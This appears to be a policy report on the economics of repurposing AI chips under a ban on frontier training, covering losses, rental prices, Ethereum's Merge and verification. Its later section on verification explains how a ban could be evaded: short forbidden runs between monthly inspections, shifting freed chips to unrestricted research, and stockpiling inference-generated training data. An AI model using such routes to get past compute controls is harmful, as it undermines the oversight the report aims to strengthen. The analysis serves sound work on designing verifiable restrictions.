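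Google and Meta could most easily find uses for their freed chips, because they could move them to their own advertising businesses without finding outside customers. If half of their labs' compute goes to R&D, a ban would free about 1.3 million H100-equivalents between them. OpenAI and Anthropic have no comparable advertising business.

Advertising could not use all the freed chips at today's value per chip, though. The work of ranking posts and advertisements would have to nearly triple to take all 3.1 million H100-equivalents. Meta and Google could already have bought more chips for this work if they expected them to be profitable, so they would use extra chips only if these were cheap. Each extra chip would probably add less revenue than the last. Some of the work is also training, since companies must keep retraining the models that predict what people will click on. A low FLOP cap might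 cover the largest of these models.

Ordinary computing is an even bigger market. McKinsey's *The future of AI workloads* puts world data center demand in 2025 at 82.3 gigawatts, of which 38.3 went to work other than AI. Most of that is websites, databases, payroll and email, which run on general-purpose processors. An AI chip does the same simple operation on thousands of numbers at once, so it is very slow at running a database, which follows long chains of small decisions, each depending on the last.

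An AI server with eight H100s typically also has enough ordinary processors to offer 224 virtual processors, along with about two terabytes of ordinary memory. At Nebius's October prices, those would rent for about $13 an hour, compared with $36 for the eight H100s. An owner who moved to ordinary cloud work would therefore earn about a third as much at best, with the H100s, the most expensive parts of the server, switched off.

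McKinsey also projects that inference will grow 35% a year until 2030, far below the tenfold growth in Epoch AI's proxies. The figures aren't directly comparable because McKinsey measures electrical power, and chips produce more tokens per watt every year. At 35% a year, inference would take about two and a half years to fill the capacity that training used in 2025, if nobody built new capacity for it in the meantime.

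### Scientific computing

One obstacle for scientists is that many simulations need 64-bit arithmetic. A 64-bit, or double-precision, number holds about 16 significant decimal digits, a 32-bit number about seven, and the 16-bit numbers common in AI three or four at most.

Suppose a simulation tracks a quantity that starts at 10,000 and grows by 0.0001 at each step. Near 10,000, neighboring 32-bit numbers are about 0.001 apart, so the computer rounds each sum back to 10,000. After a million steps the answer should be 10,100, but the computer still gives 10,000. In 64 bits the gap is about two trillionths, and the answer comes out right. Simulations of climate, airflow or chemical reactions add up many small changes in this way, or subtract large, nearly equal numbers.

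Not all scientific programs need 64-bit precision for every calculation. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts moved its main forecasts to 32 bits in 2021, and programs that simulate molecules often use 64 bits only for the most sensitive calculations. But rewriting and checking an old program takes years of skilled work, so scientists could not convert their programs quickly in response to a ban.

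The chips vary widely. The table compares Nvidia's AI chips with the AMD chip in El Capitan, the American nuclear weapons computer that ranked first on the TOP500 list of supercomputers in November 2025. An exaflop is a billion billion operations a second.

| Chip | Peak 64-bit speed per chip (trillion operations a second) | Number of chips | Peak 64-bit speed in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 34 | 100,000 | 3.4 exaflops |
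| Nvidia B200 | about 40 | 100,000 | 4.0 exaflops |
| Nvidia B300 | about 1.3 | 100,000 | 0.13 exaflops |
| AMD MI300A, in El Capitan | 61 | 44,544 | 2.7 exaflops |

On paper, a site with 100,000 H100s is faster than El Capitan at 64-bit arithmetic, which El Capitan was built for. A site with the same number of B300s, which are newer and much better at AI, has about a twentieth of El Capitan's speed at this arithmetic, because Nvidia removed most of the 64-bit circuits to make room for AI work. Google's TPUs have no 64-bit circuits and must emulate them in software. Simulation would therefore suit the older sites best and be a poor fit for a growing share of the newest. Nvidia's plans suggest further specialization. According to Observer, the company announced in November 2026 a separate version of its Rubin chip for scientific simulation, due in 2028.

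Even where the chips suit scientific work, researchers have little money to rent them. Governments run programs that give researchers AI computing, mostly for free. The table compares three of these programs with Colossus 2, which Epoch AI considers the largest known AI data center, at about 1.5 million H100-equivalents.

| Public system | Chips | H100-equivalents | Budget | Share of Colossus 2 |
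|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isambard-AI, Bristol (opened 2025) | 5,448 | about 5,400 | £225 million | 0.4% |
| JUPITER, Jülich, Germany (opened 2025) | about 24,000 | about 24,000 | about €500 million | 1.6% |
| Solstice, Argonne, Illinois (announced 2025) | 100,000 | about 250,000 | Not disclosed | 17% |

India's national AI program offers about 38,000 chips to researchers and start-ups at a subsidized price of roughly 65 rupees an hour, well under a dollar. In the United States, the National Science Foundation has run a pilot of the National AI Research Resource since January 2024, using computing time that agencies and companies contribute. A federal task force had recommended spending $2.6 billion over six years on the full version. At $2.74 an hour, that budget would rent about 18,000 H100s around the clock, or 2% of the capacity an R&D ban would free at OpenAI alone.

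Renting all 3.1 million freed H100-equivalents would cost about $27 billion a year even at $1 an hour each, three times the National Science Foundation's budget. No private customer is ready to spend that much. A government could decide to, and the science might be worth it, but the money would be a public subsidy to the owners of the chips.

Scientists could also become larger buyers of inference, which needs no 64-bit arithmetic. Epoch AI found that 25% of mathematics preprints acknowledged help from AI in August 2026, up from 4% in April, and that 17% of biology preprints acknowledged using a language model. UNESCO counts about nine million researchers worldwide. To use up the freed capacity, each would have to use about a third of an H100 around the clock, which would cost roughly $8,000 a year at October's rental prices. Some laboratories might consider that good value, though few have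 budgeted for it today.

Much AI-based science involves training, so a restriction has to specify whether that training is allowed. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took about 3 × 10²¹ FLOP, too little to need approval under the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty. ESM3, a later protein model, took 1.07 × 10²⁴, just above the level at which the treaty would ban training. Evo 2, which was trained on DNA, took about twice as much as ESM3. A cap of 10²⁵ FLOP would allow all three. An exemption for all scientific training would be hard to defend, because biology models pose their own dangers. Evo 2's developers excluded viruses that infect humans, animals and plants from its training data for that reason.

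### What happened to Ethereum's miners

A large stock of general-purpose chips has lost its main use overnight once before. Until September 15, 2022, people earned money from the cryptocurrency Ethereum by mining, which meant running graphics cards that competed to solve puzzles. That day, a change known as the Merge replaced mining with a system that needs almost no computing. Unlike Bitcoin's machines, these were ordinary graphics cards, which can run games, render films, mine other coins and do some AI work.

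Just before the Merge, Ethereum paid miners about 13,000 ether a day, worth around $21 million, and afterward it paid them nothing. The main coins that graphics cards could still mine, Ethereum Classic, Ravencoin and Ergo, together paid about $1 million a day at that month's prices.

| For one Nvidia RTX 3080 card | Income per day | Electricity per day, at $0.10 a kilowatt-hour |
|---|---|---|
| Mining Ethereum, just before the Merge | about $2.40 | $0.55 |
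| Mining the remaining coins, if every card had moved to them | about $0.11 | $0.55 |

Miners moved some cards to Ethereum Classic, whose network grew several times larger within a day. Most people's earnings there fell below the cost of electricity, and most of Ethereum's cards ended up mining nothing. The cards' resale value held up better than their mining income. A used RTX 3080 sold for well over $1,000 in early 2022 and for around $600 or less by September. Most of that drop came before the Merge, as the price of ether fell and miners anticipated the change. Gamers still wanted the cards, so owners could recover part of the cost.

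AI soon became a huge market for chips, but it did not rescue the miners. OpenAI released ChatGPT eleven weeks after the Merge, and developers began buying as many data center chips as they could. They wanted chips with 80 gigabytes of memory and fast links between them, but an RTX 3080 usually has 10 gigabytes. CoreWeave, a former Ethereum miner, benefited from the boom, but it had begun moving into cloud computing years earlier and bought new chips for it.

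Ethereum's network had more than ten times the computing power of Ethereum Classic's, so there was nowhere for most of the cards to go. AI chips would have a larger remaining market relative to the capacity freed, because inference already uses about as much of OpenAI's compute as R&D does, and around half as much at Anthropic. They also have a much wider margin over their running costs. Electricity took almost a quarter of a miner's income before the Merge. An H100 rents for $2.74 an hour and uses about 12 cents' worth of electricity in that time, at 8 cents a kilowatt-hour. Its rent could fall by 90% and still cover the power bill, though little would be left for staff, the building or debt payments.

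## Adding up the loss, with a worked example

A chip that earns more than its electricity costs is worth leaving on, but its owner can still lose money. The owner also has to recover the purchase price, pay for the building and repay any loans. Working out the loss starts with sorting the money into three groups.

| Group | What belongs to it | What reuse does for it |
|---|---|---|
| Already spent | Installed chips, finished buildings, grid connections | Keeps them earning, usually at a lower rate |
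| Owed under contract | Leases, binding purchase orders, loans secured on chips | Helps only if the tenant or borrower can still pay |
| Expected | Next year's orders, share prices that depend on future models | Little, and it may reduce new orders |

An order counts as owed money if the buyer would have to pay for it even after cancelling. If the buyer can cancel for a fee, only the fee counts as owed money, and the rest of the order is expected money.

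### Chips and buildings already paid for

*Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent over $210 billion on equipment and buildings in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier, and more than $515 billion in the first nine months. Not all of it went to AI, and at least a quarter of Amazon's spending was outside its cloud business.

Reuse protects most of this money. The owner loses only the difference between the two incomes, as in the earlier example of the $30,000 chip.

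Some owners already expected to use their sites less for training over time. For *Rethinking AI Demand Part 1* (2025), the consulting firm Alvarez & Marsal interviewed people who plan capacity for cloud companies or build data centers. One thought that a site using 100 megawatts for training might need only 60 or 70 after five to ten years. For owners like that, a ban would bring forward a change they had already planned, so their *V*₀ (the value of the site without a restriction) already reflects a decline in training. The interviewees had reason to sound confident about the sites they were building, but one still thought that some sites built only for training might end up mothballed.

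### How long a chip lasts

The loss also depends on how many more years the equipment could earn income. Alphabet, Google's parent company, told investors that its servers and networking equipment generally have useful lives of six years, and its data centers seven to 40 years. Servers and networking made up about 65% of its infrastructure spending in the third quarter. If nearly all of Alphabet's $51.4 billion went to infrastructure, about $33 billion paid for equipment it expects to replace by 2032, and about $18 billion paid for buildings that could outlast several generations of chips.

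Critics think six years is too long. Alvarez & Marsal put the life of a chip used for training at under three years, but their source was a news report about one unnamed Google engineer. *Economics of the AI Build-Out* (Burch, 2025) also says many AI chips last less than three years. Neither source distinguishes chips that fail under constant heavy use from chips that still work but can't compete with better ones. Rents for older chips rose during 2026, which counts against the critics, though a glut could reverse the rise.

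The accounting life changes the loss an owner reports, but not the real loss. Suppose the ban on training arrives when the $30,000 chip is two years old. Its remaining income would have been worth about $18,800, and the chip is worth $15,100 after conversion to the best permitted use, so the real loss is about $3,700. An owner who spreads the purchase price over six years has the chip on its books at $20,000 and would report a loss of about $4,900. An owner who spreads it over three years has the chip at $10,000 and would report no loss.

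A short chip life therefore weakens the case that a ban wastes chips, because if AI chips are nearly worthless after three years, a ban can't destroy many years of income from them.

### Leases, purchase orders and loans

Cloud companies have promised much more than they have spent this year. *Leases Not Yet Commenced* (Sean, 2026) explains that American accounting rules keep a lease off the tenant's balance sheet until the landlord hands over a usable building, which for a data center means a finished hall with working cooling and power. Until then, the tenant pays no rent and reports its total future payments in a footnote. Microsoft, Meta, Alphabet, Amazon and Oracle together reported about $1.3 trillion of these leases. Microsoft's will start between its 2027 and 2034 fiscal years, and Meta's between late 2026 and 2036.

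The same companies have also promised to buy $1.9 trillion of other things, including equipment, construction and energy, according to a Bloomberg count reported in IT之家's *AI 基建掀起军备竞赛*. Most of the company figures below come from HeadTopics' *Tech Giants Face $3.2 Trillion Off-Balance-Sheet Debt for AI Data Centers* (2026).

| Company | All future commitments | Leases not yet started |
|---|---|---|
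| Alphabet | $1,060 billion | $131 billion |
| Meta | $866 billion | $356 billion |
| Microsoft | $593 billion | about $365 billion |
| Amazon | $453 billion | $165 billion |
| Oracle | $322 billion | $288 billion |

Microsoft's lease figure is Sean's total minus the other four. HeadTopics is an aggregator, and its company totals add up to slightly more than Bloomberg's $3.2 trillion. The totals also include things a restriction on training wouldn't affect, such as Meta's consumer devices and the rights to content that Alphabet and Amazon license.

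Reusing a leased data center can give the tenant income to pay the rent. Oracle could need that income. Its leases run for 15 to 19 years, and the company has warned that they may not match its customers' contracts, according to 中财网's *AI数据中心热潮下巨头背负1万亿租赁重压* (2026). If Oracle leases a building for 17 years and rents the computing inside it to an AI developer for five, it must find other customers for the remaining 12 years or pay the rent itself. A ban on training could cause the developer to leave at the end of its contract, or to stop paying before then. The landlord would still receive its rent as long as Oracle could pay.

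The tenant would probably need to replace the chips in that building at least twice during the lease. A long lease therefore exposes the tenant to the compute market of the 2040s, whatever happens to the chips it owns today.

Power contracts are somewhat more flexible. One of Alvarez & Marsal's interviewees, a former capacity planner at a large cloud company, said that a buyer with too much electricity might reduce or transfer the contract, then sell the connected land. That works best while other companies want the power, and fewer would if a ban reduced demand for compute.

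Guarantees also complicate the question of who owes what. Nvidia has guaranteed up to $105 billion in connection with a campus in Pike County, Ohio, where the developer SB Energy is building data centers for OpenAI. *Who Pays First* (Perera, 2026) explains from the companies' filings that each guarantee takes effect only when its building is ready for use, and that Nvidia expects the first to be ready in its 2029 fiscal year, which begins in January 2028. Even then, Nvidia would owe money only if OpenAI defaulted, and it could check the claim before it paid. If a ban in 2027 led OpenAI to abandon the project, the guarantees wouldn't yet apply.

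A landlord may also sell one of these buildings and keep the right to Nvidia's payments. If the tenant then failed, the new owner and its bank would have an empty building and no guarantee. According to Perera, no landlord has made such a sale, and Nvidia has paid nothing under the guarantees.

Loans can turn a modest loss of income into a default. CoreWeave borrowed $2.3 billion in 2023 with its Nvidia chips as collateral, and other cloud companies have taken similar loans. Suppose the owner of the $30,000 chip borrowed $24,000 at 10% interest, repaid in three equal yearly payments of about $9,650. Training would bring in $12,000 a year, enough to cover the payments, but running existing models would bring in $9,000, leaving the owner about $650 short each year.

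Yet the chip would still be worth $27,900 after conversion, more than the loan. If the lender spread the payments over five years, each year's payment would fall to about $6,330. The owner could save some of the income from the first three years to cover the last two, when income would be lower, and repay the whole loan. If the lender instead seized the chip, it might sell at the same time as many other lenders and get less than the chip could have earned.

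### Next year's orders and today's share prices

Fitzgerald estimates that the four largest spenders will probably spend about $1 trillion together in 2027 unless governments or companies slow AI development. Bank of America estimates up to $1.163 trillion, according to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026). Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive, predicted about $1.3 trillion for the five largest companies, according to *Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta* (2026), an article on a German investment site.

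If a ban leads a company to cancel a non-binding order, the company keeps its cash and loses only the profit it expected to make with the chips, so reuse has no spending to recover. Reuse can even cause the cancellation, because spare training chips take the place of new ones.

If a ban made customers stop expanding, the chipmaker Nvidia would lose much of its expected sales growth. Nvidia forecasts that its revenue will grow 75% in its 2028 fiscal year, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026). Revenue for the last three quarters of fiscal 2027 alone should come to about $342 billion, so a 75% rise would mean more than $250 billion in additional sales.

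However, some of Nvidia's exposure comes from its commitments to buy $390 billion in components and manufacturing capacity, of which $203 billion falls due in its 2028 fiscal year. If its customers cancelled, Nvidia would lose roughly 75 cents of gross profit on each dollar of cancelled sales, and it might also have to pay for memory it no longer needed.

Share prices also belong to the third group, because they depend on the profits investors expect. They can fall a long way even without a restriction on training. Large technology companies lost almost $900 billion in market value after their third-quarter reports, according to Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, citing the Financial Times. Investors were worried about how much the companies were spending.

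A slowdown might raise some share prices. Over the last year, the four largest spenders' combined free cash flow, the cash left after investment, fell by 70% to $62 billion. HeadTopics reports that Amazon and Microsoft shares rose after the American midterm elections in November, and that investors thought slower construction would ease the drain on cash, but it gives little evidence linking the two. A ban on training could also worry investors, since it would prevent the better models that some of them are counting on.

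### What a ban does to rental prices

How much income the existing chips would lose depends mostly on how far rents fall. As a rough example, suppose the five largest AI developers use 40% of the world's AI compute, close to Epoch AI's middle estimate for the end of 2025, and that half of their share goes to R&D.

Out of every 100 chips in the world, 20 are then doing frontier R&D and 80 are doing other work. A full ban on frontier R&D moves the 20 to other work, so the capacity for that work rises by 25%, from 80 chips to 100. Rents must fall until customers want the extra chips.

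The size of that fall depends on the price elasticity of demand, which measures how much more customers buy when the price drops. At an elasticity of 2, a price cut of 1% leads customers to buy about 2% more. If the elasticity is the same at every price, the new rent is:

*P*₁ = *P*₀ × (1 − *m*)^(1/*ε*)

*P*₀ is the rent before the ban, *m* is the share of world capacity that the ban moves, and *ε* is the elasticity of demand. At an elasticity of 0.5, the exponent is 2, so rent falls 36%, to 0.8² = 0.64 of its old level. The fall is this large because customers who don't want much more compute will take it only at a large discount.

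| Case | Capacity moved | Fall in rents at elasticity 2 | At elasticity 1 | At elasticity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on final training runs only, a tenth of R&D | 2% | 1% | 2% | 4% |
| Ban on all frontier R&D | 20% | 11% | 20% | 36% |
| The same ban, if R&D is 66% of the developers' compute | 26% | 14% | 26% | 46% |
| The same ban, if the developers use 60% of world compute | 30% | 16% | 30% | 51% |

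The third case uses the estimated share that Anthropic spent on R&D and internal use in the first half of 2026. The last case could become realistic within a few years. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic used 15–20% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. It calculates that their share would double in two and a half years if their compute grows a third faster than the world's. A ban would then free a larger share of the world's chips than it would today.

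The three elasticities are assumptions. The rise in rents in 2026 can't be used to measure them, because better models were arriving at the same time.

To put the percentages into dollars, suppose that all 16 million H100-equivalents running at the end of 2025 rented for $2 an hour. Their owners would take in about $280 billion a year. A ban on R&D would cut that by $56 billion at an elasticity of 1, or by $30 billion to $101 billion at the other two elasticities. A ban on only final training runs would cut it by $3 billion to $11 billion. The dollar amounts for late 2026 would be larger because the world has many more chips now, but the percentages would change only if the shares did.

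The example also assumes that the ban leaves other customers' demand unchanged and that rents adjust at once. If AI companies are still rationing their customers' usage when the ban begins, the first freed chips could serve those customers without any fall in price.

### Owners lose and buyers gain

All owners of AI chips would earn less, including those that never trained a frontier model. A regional cloud company that rents out 10,000 H100s at $2 an hour takes in about $175 million a year, so a 20% fall in rents would cost it $35 million. Its customers would save the same amount on the computing they already use. Five companies own 71% of the world's AI compute by Epoch AI's count, and they would bear most of the loss. They include Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle, which are not among the five developers.

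The table shows how the gains and losses compare under a full R&D ban, for every $100 that owners took in before it.

| Elasticity | Owners lose | Other users of compute gain | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $10.56 | $9.44 | $1.11 |
| 1 | $20.00 | $17.85 | $2.15 |
| 0.5 | $36.00 | $32.00 | $4.00 |

Before the ban, other users paid $80 of the $100, and developers paid the remaining $20 for R&D. At an elasticity of 1, the other users rent all the chips after the ban for the same $80. They save $16 on the chips they were already using, and the extra chips are worth $1.85 more to them than the rent they pay for those chips.

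About nine tenths of the owners' loss is therefore a transfer to their customers. An owner's shareholders still lose that money, but a government adding up the cost to the whole economy shouldn't count it as waste. Google and Meta are on both sides of the transfer because they run their advertising on their own chips.

The difference in the last column understates the cost of the ban. Developers presumably expected their research to be worth more than the $20 they paid to run it, or they wouldn't have done it. The ban also takes away this expected gain, which rental prices don't include. The gain could be very large, and nobody can work it out from the price of a chip.

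Under a fixed-price contract, the developer renting the chips bears the loss first. Suppose a developer has agreed to rent chips at $2 an hour for five years, and a ban pushes the market rent down to $1.60. The developer still pays $2, so the owner loses nothing unless the developer goes bankrupt or negotiates a lower price.

### If demand stalls or construction stops

Rents depend even more on whether demand grows and whether builders keep adding chips. Epoch AI expected the world's stock of AI compute to triple again in 2026. The table shows what rents would be after one year under several combinations of changes in demand and chip supply. "Demand" means the amount of compute that customers other than frontier R&D would buy at the old price.

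| After one year | Elasticity 2 | Elasticity 1 | Elasticity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| R&D ban, demand flat, construction stops | −11% | −20% | −36% |
| R&D ban, demand flat, stock of chips triples | −48% | −73% | −93% |
| No ban, demand flat (including R&D), stock of chips triples | −42% | −67% | −89% |
| R&D ban, demand doubles, construction stops | +26% | +60% | +156% |

If demand stopped growing while the stock of chips tripled, rents would collapse with or without a ban. The freed training chips would add only a few percentage points to the fall. A ban could still cause much of the fall if demand stopped growing because nobody could offer customers better models, and that would hurt owners far more than the freed chips.

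In a market like that, companies would cancel orders long before the stock of chips tripled. Their purchase commitments would make canceling harder, because a company that must pay for chips anyway has little reason to refuse them. Nvidia's commitments to its own suppliers would also push it to keep selling, at lower prices if necessary. These contracts can therefore reduce the value of the chips that companies already own.

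The last row helps explain why a halt to construction would benefit owners of working sites. If demand doubled in a year and no new chips arrived, rents would return to their old level after about four months and then keep rising. If demand grew tenfold a year, as it has recently, rents would recover in about five weeks. Existing chips might then earn more under the ban than they did before it.

### Why the loss shrinks as chips age

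A long ban doesn't cost the owner of an existing chip much more than a medium-length ban, because the chip will soon be too old to train frontier models anyway. In the earlier example, the chip trains models for three years and then does two years of lighter work, which a ban would allow.

| Age of the chip when the ban begins | Loss to the owner |
|---|---|
| New | $8,460 |
| One year | $6,210 |
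| Two years | $3,730 |
| Three years | $0 |

A ten-year ban costs the owner of a new chip $8,460, the same as a three-year ban. Anyone who buys a replacement after the ban begins knows the rules and can offer a lower price, and so avoid a similar loss.

However, most chips in use today are young. If the world's stock triples every year, about two thirds of the chips are less than a year old and only 4% are older than three. With that mix of ages, the average loss per chip would be about $7,300, close to the loss on a new one. A ban would therefore remain expensive for owners until construction slows.

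The same reasoning gives an upper limit on the loss for all the chips in the world. Suppose that rents on the existing 16 million H100-equivalents fall by a third each year as the chips age, that the chips last six years, and that future income is discounted by 10% a year. The chips earn $280 billion in the first year, so their total value is about $615 billion. If an R&D ban kept rents 20% lower throughout, the owners would lose about $123 billion, two thirds of it in the first two years. At the other elasticities, they would lose $65 billion or $221 billion. The four largest spenders invested a little under twice $123 billion last quarter.

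Rents for older chips have lately risen instead of falling, and a loss estimated from those rents would be higher. Buildings and leases don't lose value as quickly as chips do. A building can hold new chips after the old ones wear out, but only if someone still wants to buy chips for it.

### Errors that distort the total

Several common errors make the loss look larger than it is:

- Some estimates count planned spending as sunk. The four largest companies expect to spend $720–740 billion in 2026, but by the end of September they still had more than $200 billion of that to spend. *Die 730-Milliarden-Dollar-Schlacht* (2026) adds Oracle, SpaceX, CoreWeave and Nebius, which brings planned spending to about $970 billion. None of these totals measures what a ban would strand.
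- Lease totals add up payments due decades apart as if they were all due today. Oracle's $288 billion, spread evenly over 17 years and discounted at 10% a year, has a present value of about $136 billion even if the leases started tomorrow.
- The same dollar can appear twice. When a cloud company cancels a binding order, its obligation and the chipmaker's sale are two sides of one contract. A fall in share prices already includes the income that investors expect a company to lose, so nobody should add the two together.
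- Lost sales are not lost profit. A chipmaker that sells fewer chips also spends less on making them, except where it has already promised to buy the parts.
- A ban gets the blame for losses that would have happened without it. Chips lose value as newer ones arrive, and some owners would have struggled to pay their debts in any case.

Other errors make the loss look smaller. Multiplying the freed chips by today's rent assumes that the price will hold when they all come onto the market. Counting only the developers' own chips leaves out the fall in rent on everyone else's chips. Treating a signed lease as certain income ignores the risk that the tenant will no longer be able to pay.

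## Checking that a repurposed cluster still delivers restraint

A cluster that switches easily from training to inference costs its owner less under a ban, but it can also switch back easily. SpaceX handed Colossus 1 to Anthropic within weeks, and either company can end the rental on 90 days' notice. A forbidden run of 10²⁵ FLOP would take about 28 hours on 100,000 H100s, so an inspector who visited once a month could miss it.

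A cluster may advance the frontier without returning to frontier training, because developers use inference to build better models. They can also move freed chips to research that the restriction doesn't cover, as OpenAI's researchers did after the company restricted work on Astra on August 7, 2026. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that, in the following week, the chips assigned to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59.2%, while those assigned to reinforcement learning on other models rose by 17.2%, making up for about 85% of the fall. These figures imply that Astra had about a quarter of those chips beforehand, and that their total use fell by only about 2%.

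These data cover only one week at one company, but they are the best published on where freed chips go. Reuse worked almost perfectly for the owner but did much less for restraint, because the chips went to training and experiments on other models.

### How inference feeds the next model

In each round of reinforcement learning, chips running inference write the attempts, and training chips then adjust the weights. Suppose a round has 10,000 programming problems, with 100 attempts at each and 10,000 tokens in each attempt, for a total of 10 billion tokens. In the earlier batching example, eight H100s serving 128 customers produce about 4,800 tokens a second, so 100,000 H100s could write all the attempts in about three minutes. That work would look like three minutes of serving customers to someone watching only the chips.

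The text would take up about 40 gigabytes, which fits on a phone. A ban on training would stop the developer from adjusting the weights, so the model couldn't improve from round to round. But the developer could keep the good attempts as examples for a later model.

Models also generate training data. A large model can answer millions of questions, and a developer can then train a smaller or newer model on the answers. If a ban covers training but not generating training data, a developer could stockpile data throughout the ban and train on it afterward.

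Aaron Scher, the lead author of the draft treaty, suggests in a later paper, *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), that rules could limit how much AI-generated data a developer uses, which models may produce it, or which subjects it covers. Inspectors would then need proof of what data went into a model, and he says the methods for that still need research.

### How much research AI agents do

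AI agents can write research code, start experiments and read the results. All of this is inference on an existing model, so a ban that covered only training runs would allow it.

Anthropic and OpenAI published measurements of this work in September 2026. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Anthropic used internal records such as Slack messages to rate its research tasks on a scale devised by Epoch AI. The scale runs from AL0, with no AI involvement, to AL5, where AI works with no human in the loop. At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, it completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises.

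By August, Claude was working at AL4 on 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, Anthropic concedes that there is no standard method for such measurements and that using AI systems to evaluate AI-generated work carries risks.

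OpenAI instead divided the total time its researchers' agents ran by the hours its researchers worked. Before June, agents ran for less time than people worked, but by mid-August they ran for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work. OpenAI also used an AI classifier to judge whether agents succeeded. Success rates generally rose between January and July, but people had to step in at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

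The median OpenAI researcher used more than $600 of inference a day at the prices outside customers pay. That would rent about nine H100s around the clock at October's price of $2.74 an hour each, though actual use was probably lower because OpenAI's prices include its profit. Much AI-led research can therefore run on a very small part of a large cluster.

Hours of agent time exaggerate the effect on research. Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* reports an Anthropic study in which agents logged six times as many hours as the employees directing them. The agents spent about 80% of their session time waiting for human input. If the logged hours include that waiting, the agents did only about 1.2 hours of work for each hour an employee worked.

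People's remaining tasks also limit the gain, which engineers call Amdahl's law. If AI speeds up a share *p* of the work by a factor *s*, the whole job speeds up by:

1 / (1 − *p* + *p*/*s*)

If the 26% of work that Claude leads took no time at all, and nothing else changed, research would go only 1.35 times as fast. If the work at AL3 also took a third less time, research would go 1.9 times as fast. These time savings are hypothetical, but they show how agents could be involved in nearly all of the work without doubling its pace. Human review of code has already become the bottleneck at Anthropic, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

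The direct evidence on pace is mixed. In its August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic wrote that AI made its research significantly faster but that it did not yet believe the work was moving twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). In November, METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, published a study based on about 11 weeks of access to Anthropic's records, staff and unreleased models. According to *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos*, in the Argentine newspaper Diario Popular, the study found that models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before on Anthropic's own index of tests (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI and said that growth in computing power did not explain it.

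The two findings conflict less than they seem. If AI accounts for 80% of the extra speed, it made progress about 1.7 times as fast, which is still less than double. The index may also exaggerate the improvement because it favors tasks that are easy to check, and progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, so readers have to trust METR's judgment. One year of data can't show that the faster pace will last.

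Staff opinions are weaker evidence. In informal Slack polls, some Anthropic employees said the newest model let them work up to 12 times as fast. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which examined an earlier Anthropic report, cited METR's research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. *When AI Builds AI*, from Georgetown University's research center CSET, warns that nearly all the evidence depends on patchy, voluntary disclosures by companies.

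AI agents still need to test their ideas, which usually means training a model. Scher cites an estimate that about half of the technical advances in two well-known models came from experiments on fewer than eight H100-equivalents. He adds that many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so developers need far more compute to find out which to keep. A ban on large experiments would therefore slow AI-led research, but nobody has publicly established by how much. A ban on final training runs alone would let agents continue their experiments and free up more chips for them.

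### Compute overhang

If chip makers keep selling chips while a ban prevents large training runs, a compute overhang builds up. When the ban ends, a developer could jump straight to a run many times larger than any before it.

The table shows how large the jump could be after a two-year ban if the stock of chips triples each year, as it did in 2025, and better methods cut the FLOP needed for a given ability by a factor of three each year, as the draft treaty assumes.

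| During the two years | Growth in chips | Gain from better methods | Largest possible run, compared with today |
|---|---|---|---|
| Construction and research both continue | 9 times | 9 times | 81 times |
| Construction continues, research stops | 9 times | None | 9 times |
| Construction stops, research continues | None | 9 times | 9 times |
| Both stop | None | None | The same |

Without a ban, developers would also have reached 81 times after two years, but through several generations of models. People would have had time to study each one and adapt to it.

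Sam Altman, who heads OpenAI, made this point in his 2023 essay *Planning for AGI and beyond*, writing that developing advanced AI sooner would probably make change more gradual, partly because there would be less of an overhang. The AI researcher Nora Belrose argued the same year, in *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire*, that a pause would build up an overhang and lead to a sudden jump when it ended. Altman has since moved somewhat toward restraint. In September 2026, according to Ghaffary in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, he was among the executives urging a slower pace, though he argued that companies would manage it themselves.

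Successful reuse makes the overhang worse by adding to the stock of chips that could train models after the ban ends. If converted clusters earn good money, their owners have the cash and the motive to buy more chips. If nobody wanted the freed capacity, chip orders would collapse and the stock would grow slowly. More profitable reuse therefore answers the sunk-cost objection better but strengthens the overhang objection, unless the new chips are poor at training.

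Supporters of a slowdown answer that extra time is worth the risk of a jump. In September, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, called for companies to slow down voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*). Anthropic wants a mechanism that would let several developers in several countries slow down or pause together and check on one another. According to The Next Web, it reasons that a pause by one company would only change who leads.

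This disagreement depends on how much safety researchers can learn from existing models. If they need to study stronger models to find the important problems, a pause delays their work too. If they already have more problems than they can handle, they lack time. Some evidence supports the second possibility. Raj reported in *AI is now building AI* that Anthropic gave about 6% of its AI research compute to safety work in a sample week in July, but cautioned that such work can take a lot of time without using many chips. If so, a pause would help safety research mainly by giving researchers more months, and the freed chips would matter less.

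Governments could also cap chip production, so that no overhang accumulates. The three Berkeley professors propose a halt, and Scher and colleagues would stop factories that inspectors can't monitor. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compared eight proposals for international agreements and found production caps in only two. Its authors, Koopmanschap and Barten, think a halt is feasible because the industry is concentrated. Taiwan's TSMC makes almost all of the most advanced chips, three firms make the fast memory that AI chips need, and only the Dutch firm ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits.

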